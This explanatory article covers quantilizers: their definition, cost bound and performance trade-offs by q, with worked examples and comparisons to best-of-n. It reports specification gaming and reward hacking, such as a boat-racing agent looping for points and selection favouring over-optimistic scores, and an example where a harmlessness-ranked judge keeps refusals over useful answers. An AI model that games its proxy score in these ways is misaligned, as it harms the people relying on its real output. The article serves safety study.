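# How the size of q trades safety against performance in quantilizers, and whether a 10 percent quantilizer is too weak to compete

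## What is a quantilizer, and what does q control?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from among its better options instead of taking the one that scores highest. It needs a way of scoring actions, a trusted probability distribution over actions, and a number q between 0 and 1 that sets how far down the ranking it can pick. A 10 percent quantilizer, with q = 0.1, draws from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe. She wanted to address the problems that arise when a powerful system pursues an imperfect goal as far as it can. A quantilizer may perform worse than an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, and how much worse depends heavily on q.

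### The trouble with maximizing

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they have the system rank its actions by a proxy score, a measurable quantity such as money earned or points in a game. The system cannot measure an action's true value, which is how good the action is by the designers' real wishes. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest proxy score, and it does fine as long as that action also has the highest true value.

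MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, includes her example of how a maximizer's score can leave out something people care about. The maximizer's task is to make money on the stock market, and its score counts only profit, so it has no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. A human trader would not need to be told to avoid one, but the maximizer will choose a strategy that causes a crash if that is the most profitable one available.

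The amount by which the proxy score overstates an action's true value is the action's hidden cost. With U for the proxy score and V for the true value, the hidden cost of an action a is

$$c(a) = U(a) - V(a)$$

A trade that earns \$10 million and does \$500 million of damage to everyone else has a proxy score of 10, a true value of −490 and a hidden cost of 500.

Searching harder makes hidden cost more of a problem. Picking the top of a long list by proxy score selects both for real quality and for errors that inflate the score. A short list of ordinary trades probably contains no large errors of this kind, but a list of every trade a very capable system could think of might contain many. Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

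Specification gaming has already happened on a small scale, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples. A learning agent playing the racing game CoastRunners got its best score by travelling in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and it never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which counted as velocity. Carey points out that designers sometimes value this kind of creativity because it shows them where the score needs patching. That attitude is reasonable for a video game, but much less so for a system whose first mistake might be a market crash.

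### The base distribution and the definition

Taylor's answer is to have the quantilizer select from a base distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. For stock trading, the base distribution could be a model of what competent traders do, in which sensible trades are common and market-wrecking ones very rare. "Trusted" means only that the designers are willing to accept the average risk of an action drawn from the distribution at random, so it may still include some bad actions.

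The quantilizer then works as follows. Rank all the actions by proxy score. Start at the top and go down, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. Discard everything below that line, and draw one action at random from what is left, in proportion to the base probabilities. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, a q-quantilizer takes a with probability

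$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top } q \text{ of the ranking} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The surviving probabilities add up to q, so dividing them by q makes them add up to 1, as the probabilities of all possible choices must. Actions with equal scores can be ranked in any order, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is needed to bring the total to 1.

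The fraction q measures probability, not the number of actions. Suppose a system can think of a million bizarre trading strategies that outscore everything a human would normally try, and each has a base probability of one in a billion. Together they make up a thousandth of the base distribution. A maximizer would always choose one of them, while a 10 percent quantilizer would do so 1 percent of the time (0.001 divided by 0.1).

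The proxy score only determines which actions the quantilizer can choose. Among those actions, it samples in proportion to the base distribution, so an action that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. A 10 percent quantilizer is therefore no more likely to choose the highest-scoring action than any other eligible action with the same base probability.

### Which way q runs

In this invented example, 100 plans are equally likely under the base distribution and have proxy scores from 1 to 100. The plan with the top score is a disaster with a hidden cost of 1,000, and the other 99 have no hidden cost.

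| q | Plans the agent may draw | Chance of each | Average proxy score | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 100 | 1% | 50.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | the best 50 | 2% | 75.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | the best 10 | 10% | 95.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | the single best | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

A smaller q means harder selection, a higher proxy score and weaker safety, so a 1 percent quantilizer is more aggressive than a 10 percent one. People can easily misread this, because "10 percent" sounds like a low power setting and "1 percent" like an even lower one. Carey calls q the leniency, which helps in remembering the direction, since a more lenient examiner passes more of the class.

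The average true value, which is the proxy score minus the hidden cost, is 40.5 at q = 1, 55.5 at q = 0.5, −4.5 at q = 0.1 and −900 at q = 0.01. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 improves the result, but lowering it further to 0.1 or 0.01 makes the result far worse. Different invented numbers could move the turning point or remove it. For example, if the disastrous plan had a proxy score of 40, quantilizers with q at 0.5 or below would never choose it, and the one with q = 0.01 would do best.

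At q = 1 the quantilizer discards no actions and simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it behaves more like a maximizer, though only, as Carey specifies, over the actions to which the base distribution gives some probability. An action the base distribution never produces still has probability zero in the quantilizer, because zero divided by any q is zero. A quantilizer based on human trades therefore can't find strategies that no human trader would ever have tried, whereas an unrestricted system can, because its developers train or run it to raise its score with no cap on how far it departs from a trusted base distribution. The quantilizer has more strategies to find if its base distribution spreads at least a little probability very widely.

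In return for these limits, designers get a guarantee called the cost bound. If hidden cost is never negative, the expected hidden cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The bound holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The invented example reaches this ceiling because its one costly plan is also its top-scoring plan. Since the bound is a multiple of the risk already in the base distribution, a tenfold increase may be acceptable if that risk is negligible, but not if it is serious. According to MIRI, no other rule with the same ceiling on cost gets a higher expected proxy score.

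### Where the idea came from

Taylor's forum post "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint" appeared on 28 September 2015. The *Quantilization* topic page on the discussion site LessWrong lists it along with a second post from January 2016 that presents quantilizers as a way around Goodhart's law. The formal paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", is among the papers from the *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Carey credits it as the first formal proposal for dealing with systems that game their scores. He adds that Mishra and colleagues independently developed the same method for planning in 2017, where the unreliable score was a learned model's estimate of how well a plan would turn out.

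Quantilizers can be built on a small scale. Carey built them for three simple games by sorting recorded human play by proxy score and training a neural network to imitate only the best-scoring part. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair for an agent acting in the open world, where nobody has a complete list of actions to rank. MIRI's account of Taylor's paper notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and that it does badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

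MIRI presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, but the two can behave quite differently. A satisficer accepts any action that clears a set threshold. One well-known objection is that building a maximizer and handing it the task is a very effective way to clear a threshold, and nothing in the definition of a satisficer gives it a reason not to. A quantilizer's base distribution limits how often it would do this. If one trader in a million would respond to the job by building a maximizer, a 10 percent quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000 tries, and a 1 percent quantilizer at most once in 10,000. This protection depends on the move being rare in the base distribution, so it might be much weaker if that distribution modelled the habits of AI engineers.

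A satisficer's threshold is a fixed score, so its designers have to know beforehand what counts as a good score, and if they set it too low, nearly everything passes. A quantilizer instead uses a position in the ranking of actions by score, so it keeps the same share of the base distribution whether the task is easy or hard.

### What it means to compete

Safety alone isn't enough to recommend a design. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that doing nothing is also quite safe, but it doesn't help relative to what would have happened anyway. He therefore asks whether each proposal is competitive as well as aligned. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could build the system this way without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would fill the economic niches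 that people want advanced AI to fill.

One of the designs Hubinger reviews trains a model to imitate a human who can ask the model itself questions. He thinks the training could be affordable for work that is mostly thinking, but the trained model might still not perform well enough. That depends on whether people can break hard problems into easier pieces or whether some problems need insights that no such procedure can reproduce. A similar doubt applies to a quantilizer whose base distribution is human actions, because it can't choose an action better than the best one in the base.

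A quantilizer is competitive, then, to the extent that it comes close to an unrestricted system in performance and in the cost to build and run it. The obvious way to build one is to draw many actions from a model of the base distribution, score them all and choose at random among the best, which takes more draws as q shrinks. (Best-of-n, a common technique with language models, also draws and scores n outputs, but returns the top one.) On average it takes ten draws to get one action from the top tenth, a hundred for the top hundredth and a million for the top millionth. So a developer who shrinks q to catch up with a rival's performance gives up some of the safety guarantee and also pays more for every decision. Training a network on the top slice, as Carey did, moves much of that expense from running the system to building it, but someone still has to collect enough examples for the top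 slice to contain anything worth imitating.

Matching the strongest rival is only one possible standard for how well a quantilizer must perform. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on getting useful work safely from models that predict text, sets a different standard for its own cautious method. The method must deliver something that substantially changes the risk from AI and that models at the level of a median human could not have delivered.

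## Does a 10 percent quantilizer throw away useful capability?

Suppose a developer spends a lot of money training a model that can write software and plan research, then runs it as a 10 percent quantilizer to make it safer. The system never uses nine tenths of what the model would have produced. A rival runs an equally good model without this limit. According to the objection, the cautious developer has thrown away most of what it paid for and will lose its customers to the rival, so its safer design will help nobody.

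Nobody seems to have published this exact objection. The closest is Adam Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which also concludes that quantilizers probably can't compete, but for different reasons.

A 10 percent quantilizer discards 90 percent of the base distribution's probability, but it does not lose capability in proportion.

### Probability mass and capability

An agent can carry out only one of the plans it considers, so the others go unused whichever one it picks. Its performance depends on how good the chosen plan is.

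A quantilizer discards from the bottom of the ranking, so the average proxy score of what remains can't be lower than the average of the whole. Let T be the average score of the top tenth and R the average score of the rest. The base distribution's average is 0.1T + 0.9R, and the quantilizer's gain over it is

$$T - (0.1\,T + 0.9\,R) = 0.9\,(T - R)$$

Every action in the top tenth scores at least as high as every action in the rest, so T is at least as large as R and the gain is never negative. The gain is zero only if every action has the same score. In the earlier example of 100 plans scoring from 1 to 100, T is 95.5, R is 45.5 and the gain is 45 points.

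Suppose a model fixes a certain bug in 10 percent of its attempts, and tests show which attempts worked. Imitation fixes the bug 10 percent of the time. A 10 percent quantilizer that ranks attempts by the tests fixes it every time, because the 90 percent it discards is all failed code. The developer pays for the computing that produced the failures but loses no ability to fix the bug.

Discarded probability doesn't measure lost capability. In the earlier example, the maximizer discards 99 of the 100 plans and gets the highest score, the 10 percent quantilizer discards 90 and scores in between, and imitation discards none and gets the lowest score.

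So the objection fails as a claim about discarded probability. A 10 percent quantilizer can still lose useful capability in several ways, which need different remedies.

### The best plan stays rare

A 10 percent quantilizer is at its greatest disadvantage against a maximizer. It can make an action at most 10 times likelier than it was in the base distribution, which keeps rare successes rare as well as rare disasters. If the best plan has a base probability of one in a million, the quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 decisions. A company making 100 such decisions a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for it to be chosen.

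How much this matters depends on how much better the best plan is than the other good ones. In the example with 100 plans, the quantilizer averages 95.5, only slightly less than the maximizer's 100. Now suppose the plans in the top tenth are worth about 95, except that one in every million plans overall is worth 10,000. The quantilizer's average rises only to about 95.1, while the maximizer gets 10,000. Routine office work is probably closer to the first case, but a discovery that opens up a new industry might be closer to the second.

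The quantilizer falls short here because it discards too few plans. The top tenth includes the exceptional plan, but it also includes a great many ordinary good plans, and the quantilizer draws among them all in proportion to their base probabilities. For it to choose the exceptional plan half the time, q would have to be two in a million. The expected hidden cost could then be as much as 500,000 times that of the base distribution.

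*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Choosing at random from the heap is very likely safe. A random choice will also very likely miss a single outstanding apple. The survey describes the designer's acceptable level of risk as a knob. As the designer turns it up, performance seems to improve and the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly all at once. A designer who shrinks q to reach a rare, outstanding plan is therefore accepting more risk without knowing at what point the system will fail.

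When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it wrote that agents that look for good strategies instead of the best ones seem less likely to find extraordinary strategies, which reduces both the benefits and the risks of systems smarter than people. Jermyn gives the example of a system that takes a single sample from a model of good human behaviour. This system is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution.

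Some recent evidence suggests that selecting too gently wastes a good ranking. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The selection step received 75 candidates and spread its choice over several high-scoring ones. A parameter called β set how strongly the choice favoured high scores, with β = 0 leaving the model unsteered. The unsteered model completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. The better settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, but a very soft setting, β = 0.5, lost most of that gain.

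This kind of soft selection favours higher scores gradually, with no cutoff, so β doesn't translate directly into q. The experiment also doesn't support selecting as hard as possible, because harder selection increasingly favoured candidates with over-optimistic scores. No single β gave the best results on both safe completion and safety violations for every type of scoring error.

If the base distribution contains rare plans that are much better, and the proxy score identifies them correctly, this loss is a reason to use a smaller q.

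### When the ranking is wrong

The gain of 0.9(T − R) is measured in proxy score. If the proxy ranks actions badly, the quantilizer may discard the actions with the highest true value.

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer technical questions and ranks the drafts by length, because customers have tended to like long answers. Of 100 equally likely drafts, only the 20 shortest are correct. Imitation picks any of the 100 at random, so it gives a correct answer 20 percent of the time. The 10 percent quantilizer never gives one, because it picks only from the 10 longest drafts.

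Shrinking q doesn't help, because a 1 percent quantilizer picks the longest draft. With q at 0.9, the quantilizer chooses from 90 drafts, 10 of them correct, so it succeeds 11 percent of the time. Only q = 1 recovers the full 20 percent. If the company instead ranks drafts by whether the proposed solution works when somebody tries it, the 10 percent quantilizer goes from never being right to always being right.

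This is an extreme case, and real proxies usually carry some information about true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when selecting on such a proxy helps. They write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is the hidden cost, except that here it can also be negative. They keep only outputs with a proxy score of at least t and examine how the average true value changes as t rises. A quantilizer applies the same kind of cutoff, and raising t corresponds to shrinking q.

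The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. A heavy-tailed quantity produces extreme values often enough that a very large total usually comes from one enormous component. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The outputs with the very highest scores mostly have them because of huge errors, and their true value is on average no better than that of the base distribution. The average true value instead grows without bound as t rises if the errors are independent, extreme errors are rare enough, and true value has no upper limit. Both results describe the limit of very hard selection, so neither determines what happens at q = 0.1.

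*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the correlation between a measure and the goal behind it. When the discrepancy between them is normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero very slowly as one maximizes the measure. Thicker tails can disrupt the connection much more severely.

When errors are independent of true value, selection may achieve nothing, but it can't lower the average true value, because for an error of any given size, a better output is more likely to clear the cutoff than a worse one. Selection can lower the average when errors are larger for worse outputs, as they were for the long and mistaken drafts. Kwa and colleagues note that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. *On Goodhart's law* also describes a catastrophic version of the effect, in which the tail of the discrepancy depends on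 the value of the goal.

A proxy can also understate how good an action is, which makes the hidden cost negative. A discarded action might then be better than anything the quantilizer keeps. If the proxy never understates value, a discarded action's true value is at most its proxy score, so it can't be above the cutoff score. Carey found that when the proxy can overstate value only by a limited amount but can understate it by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximization, never from a quantilizer in between. A maximizer loses at most the maximum overstatement. Imitation keeps whatever unmeasured value the human demonstrations had, while a quantilizer may discard the demonstrations that had it.

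Designers with a bad ranking should improve it if they can. If they can't, and they trust the base distribution more than the score, they can fall back on a larger q.

### Ranking by apparent safety

A 10 percent quantilizer keeps the tenth of a model's outputs with the highest proxy scores, which are not necessarily the safest. Its safety comes from the base distribution and the cost bound.

A system that did keep the safest-looking tenth of answers could lose a lot of useful capability. Suppose a bank asks a model to find the weakness in its payment software, and 5 of 100 equally likely answers identify the weakness and show how a thief would exploit it. A judge that scores answers by how harmless they look puts those five near the bottom. The top ten are refusals and advice about choosing strong passwords, so the chance of a useful answer falls from 5 percent to zero. If the judge correctly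 ranked answers by usefulness, all five would be in the top ten and the chance would rise to 50 percent.

Lowering q also has the opposite effect in such a system. A smaller q leaves only the most harmless-looking answers, so it makes the system appear safer and probably makes it less capable. This may be why the objection seems intuitive, since "keep only 10 percent" would strictly limit capability if the ranking measured caution.

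Designers of such a system can recover capability by raising q or, better, by ranking on usefulness and checking safety separately. The separate check can also fail. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that draw many responses, remove those that fail a learned safety filter and return the highest-scoring response that remains. Some unsafe responses pass the filter, and the more responses the system draws, the more likely it is that one of these outranks every safe response. In the experiments, this effect accounts for most of the increase in unsafe results. For more restrained selection methods, the paper also proves bounds that hold no matter how many responses the system draws. These bounds limit how much selection amplifies the problem, but they can't make up for a filter that lets unsafe responses through.

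### Less variety

The top tenth of a ranking may consist of near-copies of one another, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants one working answer. If 60 of 100 attempted bug fixes work, a 10 percent quantilizer discards at least 50 good fixes, but a programmer who needs only one is no worse off.

Variety matters to someone who wants several answers because any one of them might fail. Suppose a research group asks for ten approaches to a problem, and the ten highest-ranked are all variations on one idea that has a 30 percent chance of working. If the idea fails, they all fail, so the chance that at least one works is 30 percent. Ten unrelated ideas with a 20 percent chance each would give an 89 percent chance of at least one success, even though each ranks lower.

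A similar loss can occur when developers train a model on the top-scoring tenth of examples from a mix of tasks. If easy tasks tend to score higher than hard ones, the top tenth may contain very few examples of hard tasks, and the model may never learn to do them. Ranking the examples separately for each task avoids this.

A quantilizer can lose some of the variety in its base distribution, which is a reason to use a larger q or a ranking that rewards differences among answers. A maximizer would not solve this, because it takes the same top-scoring action every time unless there is a tie, whereas a 10 percent quantilizer keeps everything in the top tenth in its original proportions.

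### Jermyn's verdict and the reply

Jermyn's reasons for doubting quantilizers are closest to the complaint that the best plan stays rare, with the price of selection added. He argues that the natural way to build a quantilizer is to start with a generative model, meaning a model that has learned to produce text or actions like those in its training data. One can prompt it to describe what a good person would do to accomplish a task, draw several answers and return the best. (Strictly, that is best-of-n.)

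Jermyn then compares what selection achieves with the number of draws it requires. Researchers sometimes measure selection in bits, with one bit for each halving of the field. Choosing the top tenth is about 3.3 bits of selection and choosing the top millionth is about 20, and each further bit doubles the number of draws. He concludes that quantilizing is "likely uncompetitive on capabilities relative to just using bigger models trained for longer".

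Jermyn's second reason is that he sees little safety to be gained in return. A quantilizer only slightly more powerful than its generative model stays about as safe as the people it imitates, but a much more powerful one draws on increasingly unlikely behaviour, which weakens its safety guarantees. Changing the prompt to ask for an "extremely capable" person can also make the model more capable, but he expects that to make it more dangerous too.

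Taylor's paper includes a variant called targeted impact, in which the quantilizer needs to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. According to MIRI, this may give designers much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn couldn't see how the variant differed from the ordinary design, but he wrote that he was probably missing something.

One commenter on his post suggested getting more capability, without asking for an extreme result in any one step, by training the model on its own outputs. Its idea of pretty good biology research would improve over time, and the designers would keep asking only for pretty good research. Jermyn doubted that this would avoid the tradeoff, and arithmetic supports him. If a model learns to imitate its own top tenth exactly and then quantilizes again at 10 percent, it is choosing from the top hundredth of the original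 distribution.

Other people have given similar opinions about performance with less argument. A commenter on an introductory forum post about quantilizers thought that building one from a language model should be easy, but expected it to perform too poorly. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, one of the people proposing risk-averse AI systems called training a quantilizer an open problem. They could both be right about the difficulty, because drawing ten answers from a language model and choosing a good one is simple, but getting a trustworthy base distribution is much harder. Neither comment includes a measurement of how well such a system would perform.

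In the most important reply to Jermyn, a commenter on his post argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, such as an agent trained to raise its score by any means it can find. They aren't meant to make generative models safer. On this view, it isn't a flaw that a quantilizer is riskier than the model it draws from, as long as it is safer than the agent a developer would otherwise have built.

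This answers Jermyn's point about safety better than his point about performance. The commenter agrees that the performance loss seems important, though developers might avoid part of it by training a second model on the selected outputs. The reply also holds only if the training distribution is in fact safe and the task does not require very hard filtering. A 10 percent quantilizer meets the second condition only on tasks where the top tenth of the base distribution is good enough.

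## How much performance does each value of q buy?

The gain in average proxy score from a smaller q depends on how scores are spread across the base distribution. Most of the figures here are calculated from textbook distributions, not measured on real systems, and they describe proxy score, not true value.

### Bits of selection

A q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection, one for each halving of the options, which comes to 3.32 bits at q = 0.1. The measure goes back to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which sought to quantify how small a target an agent has hit. Yudkowsky divides the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one the agent achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result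 is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

Every action of a 10 percent quantilizer is in the top tenth, so each one scores at least 3.32 bits on this measure. The average is 4.76 bits because many draws are well above the cutoff. An imitator averages 1.44 bits by luck, so selection accounts for only 3.32 of the 4.76 bits.

Machine-learning researchers usually measure departure from a base distribution with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the actions a system takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For a quantilizer every action it can take is 1/q times likelier than before, so

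$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_q \,\|\, D) = \sum_a Q_q(a)\,\ln\frac{Q_q(a)}{D(a)} = \ln\frac{1}{q}$$

At q = 0.1, the formula ln(1/q) gives 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, of optimization. The formula is exact only if the cutoff falls between actions. For example, if a model has just two equally likely outputs, a 10 percent quantilizer always returns the better one. This makes that output twice as likely, not ten times, so the quantilizer applies only one bit of optimization.

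Bits measure how high a solution ranks, and the top-ranked solutions may score hardly better than the middle ones. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* imagines a problem where solutions score between 0 and 1 and half of them score at least 0.99. One bit of selection is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

### When scores follow a bell curve

Suppose the scores of plans in the base distribution are normally distributed. Let z be the score, in standard deviations above the mean, that a fraction q of plans exceeds, and let φ be the normal density. The average score of the plans above z is

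$$\frac{1}{q}\int_z^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}$$

because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x). For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.175, which gives a gain of 1.75 standard deviations over imitation. (Animal breeders use the same calculation when they breed only from the best part of a herd.)

| q | Bits of selection | Average gain in standard deviations | Cost multiplier, 1/q |
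|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 19.93 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q makes the multiplier in the cost bound ten times larger but raises the score by less than the previous cut did. Cutting q from 1 to 0.1 raises the score by 1.75 standard deviations, the next tenfold cut by 0.91 and the third by 0.70. Doubling the gain of a 10 percent quantilizer requires a q of about 0.0006, which gives a cost multiplier of nearly 1,700.

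If a company's plans earn \$100,000 on average with a standard deviation of \$20,000, a 10 percent quantilizer averages about \$135,000. A rival that selects from the top millionth of plans averages about \$199,000. The company using the quantilizer earns about a third less, which it might survive.

A 10 percent quantilizer could also catch up if its base distribution improved. If a better model raised the average plan by 0.91 standard deviations and left the spread unchanged, a 10 percent quantilizer using it would score as well as a 1 percent quantilizer using the old model, and the multiplier would stay at 10. The new model's ordinary behaviour would have to be as safe as the old model's.

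No other method of selection could do very much better for the same KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers base distributions whose scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of that bell curve, then for any system π, whether its developers trained it or built it by selection,

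$$\text{gain in average score} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, D)}$$

If performance under the base distribution is normally distributed, a 10 percent quantilizer raises average performance by 1.75 standard deviations. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 2.30, and the maximum gain at that divergence is 2.15 standard deviations. When q is one in a million, the quantilizer gains 4.95 standard deviations out of a maximum of 5.26.

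If scores are normally distributed, weighting each action by an exponential function of its score reaches the ceiling. The same weighting is the ideal solution when developers train a language model to raise a reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. But it doesn't cap how much likelier a single action can become. At a KL divergence of 2.30, it makes an action five standard deviations above the mean about 4,600 times likelier, while the quantilizer makes it 10 times likelier. The quantilizer's average score falls 0.39 standard deviations short of the ceiling because of its cap.

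### When a few plans are worth far more than the rest

Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't exceed this limit, but a base distribution with heavier tails can raise it. In an exponential distribution, for example, high scores become rare more slowly than under a bell curve, and the gain is ln(1/q) standard deviations. Each halving of q therefore adds 0.69 standard deviations, and sampling from the top millionth gives a gain of 13.8, compared with 4.95 under a bell curve.

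The Pareto distribution, which economists use for large incomes, has a much heavier tail. The fraction of plans that score above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest possible score and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Setting this fraction equal to q puts the cutoff at m·q^(−1/α). For α above 1, the average of everything over any cutoff is α/(α − 1) times the cutoff, and the average of the whole distribution is α/(α − 1) times m. So

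$$\frac{\text{average score of the top } q}{\text{average score of the base}} = q^{-1/\alpha}$$

If α is 2 and the company's plans again earn \$100,000 on average, the 10 percent quantilizer averages \$316,000, more than twice what it earned under the bell curve. But the rival that selects the top millionth averages \$100 million, 316 times as much as the quantilizer. If α is 3, the rival earns 46 times as much, and if α is 1.5, it earns more than 2,000 times as much.

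If scores are never negative, the cap that limits hidden cost also limits this gain, so the quantilizer's average score can't exceed 1/q times the base average. The gain approaches that maximum as α falls towards 1. A designer who insists on a tenfold cap on risk can therefore improve the average score at most tenfold, however good the ranking is.

Few real tasks have payoffs that can follow a Pareto curve all the way to the best plan in a million, if only because a plan can't earn more than its market is worth. It may also be hard to know which curve applies. A developer who has scored a thousand plans has probably not seen any from the top millionth, where two distributions that look alike over a thousand plans can differ enormously.

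### When a task is pass or fail

Many tasks have no degrees of success. A program passes its tests or it doesn't, and a proof is valid or it isn't. Suppose the base distribution succeeds with probability p and the score ranks every success above every failure. If p is at least q, the top q contains only successes. If p is smaller than q, the top q contains all the successes and fills up with failures, so successes make up p/q of it. Therefore

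$$\text{success rate} = \min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

A 10 percent quantilizer always succeeds at tasks that its base distribution gets right at least 10 percent of the time, so a smaller q would not improve performance on them. On harder tasks, it succeeds ten times as often as the base distribution. This raises a 5 percent success rate to 50 percent, but a 0.1 percent rate to only 1 percent.

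How much performance a company loses across a whole workload depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose it has 100 tasks. The base distribution succeeds 50 percent of the time on each of 60 tasks, 5 percent of the time on each of another 30, and 0.1 percent of the time on each of the last 10.

| Agent | Expected successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Imitation, q = 1 | 31.5 |
| 10 percent quantilizer | 75.1 |
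| 1 percent quantilizer | 91 |
| Maximizer | 100 |

The 10 percent quantilizer achieves more than twice as many successes as imitation. It misses about 25, of which 15 are in the middle group, and a 1 percent quantilizer would recover all 15. Guaranteeing success on the ten hardest tasks takes a 0.1 percent quantilizer. If customers pay mainly for those ten, the 10 percent quantilizer would have almost no commercial value.

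### Best-of-n

Best-of-10, which returns the top one of ten draws, sounds as if it should match a 10 percent quantilizer, and by one measure it does. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* includes a formula for how much likelier best-of-n makes an output. If P is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than the output, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio of its new probability to its old one as

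$$n\,P^{\,n-1}$$

The ratio is largest at the top of the ranking, where P is 1 and the ratio is n. So best-of-10 can't make any output more than 10 times likelier, the same cap as a 10 percent quantilizer.

A 10 percent quantilizer multiplies the probability of every output in the top tenth by 10. Best-of-10 comes close to that factor only for the very highest-scoring outputs, and at the 90th percentile its factor is 3.9. It also returns an output from outside the top tenth whenever all ten draws miss it, which happens 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If scores are normally distributed, best-of-10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the base mean, compared with 1.75 for the quantilizer.

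No distribution of scores can reverse that order. To get the highest average score without making any action more than 10 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, one should give the best action 10 times its base probability, then do the same for the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top tenth of the base distribution, so the result is the 10 percent quantilizer.

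Best-of-10 is a 10 percent quantilizer on a very small sample, since the top tenth of ten draws is a single draw. Drawing 100 outputs and choosing at random from the best 10 gives a gain of about 1.73, close to the exact quantilizer's 1.75, and keeps the cap at 10. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* recommends a more exact method, which uses samples to estimate the cutoff score and then draws until an output beats it. The commenter calls best-of-n simpler and "almost as good", which is fair when scores follow a bell curve.

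On pass-or-fail tasks, how closely best-of-10 sampling matches a 10 percent quantilizer depends on the base success rate, p. Best-of-10 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. When p is 1 percent, best-of-10 succeeds 9.6 percent of the time and the quantilizer 10 percent. When p is 10 percent, best-of-10 succeeds 65 percent of the time and the quantilizer always succeeds.

Researchers often compare selection methods by KL divergence instead of by the cap, and then the order changes. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, examined a formula that earlier papers had used for best-of-n:

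$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula for best-of-n's divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, gives only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n almost always returns the better one when n is large, so its true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when a model has so many possible outputs that it rarely repeats itself within n draws. For best-of-10 it gives 1.40, well under the 10 percent quantilizer's 2.30.

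Beirami and colleagues also analyse rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs until one reaches a threshold score and returns that one. If a fraction w of the base distribution reaches the threshold, each acceptable output becomes 1/w times likelier and all others get probability zero, so this is a quantilizer with q = w. They calculate its divergence from the base as ln(1/w) and its win rate, the chance of outscoring a fresh draw from the base (with ties counting half), as 1 − w/2. A 10 percent quantilizer therefore has a win rate of 95 percent. Best-of-10 can't do better than 10/11, or about 91 percent, because the fresh draw is as likely to be the best of the eleven as any of its ten draws.

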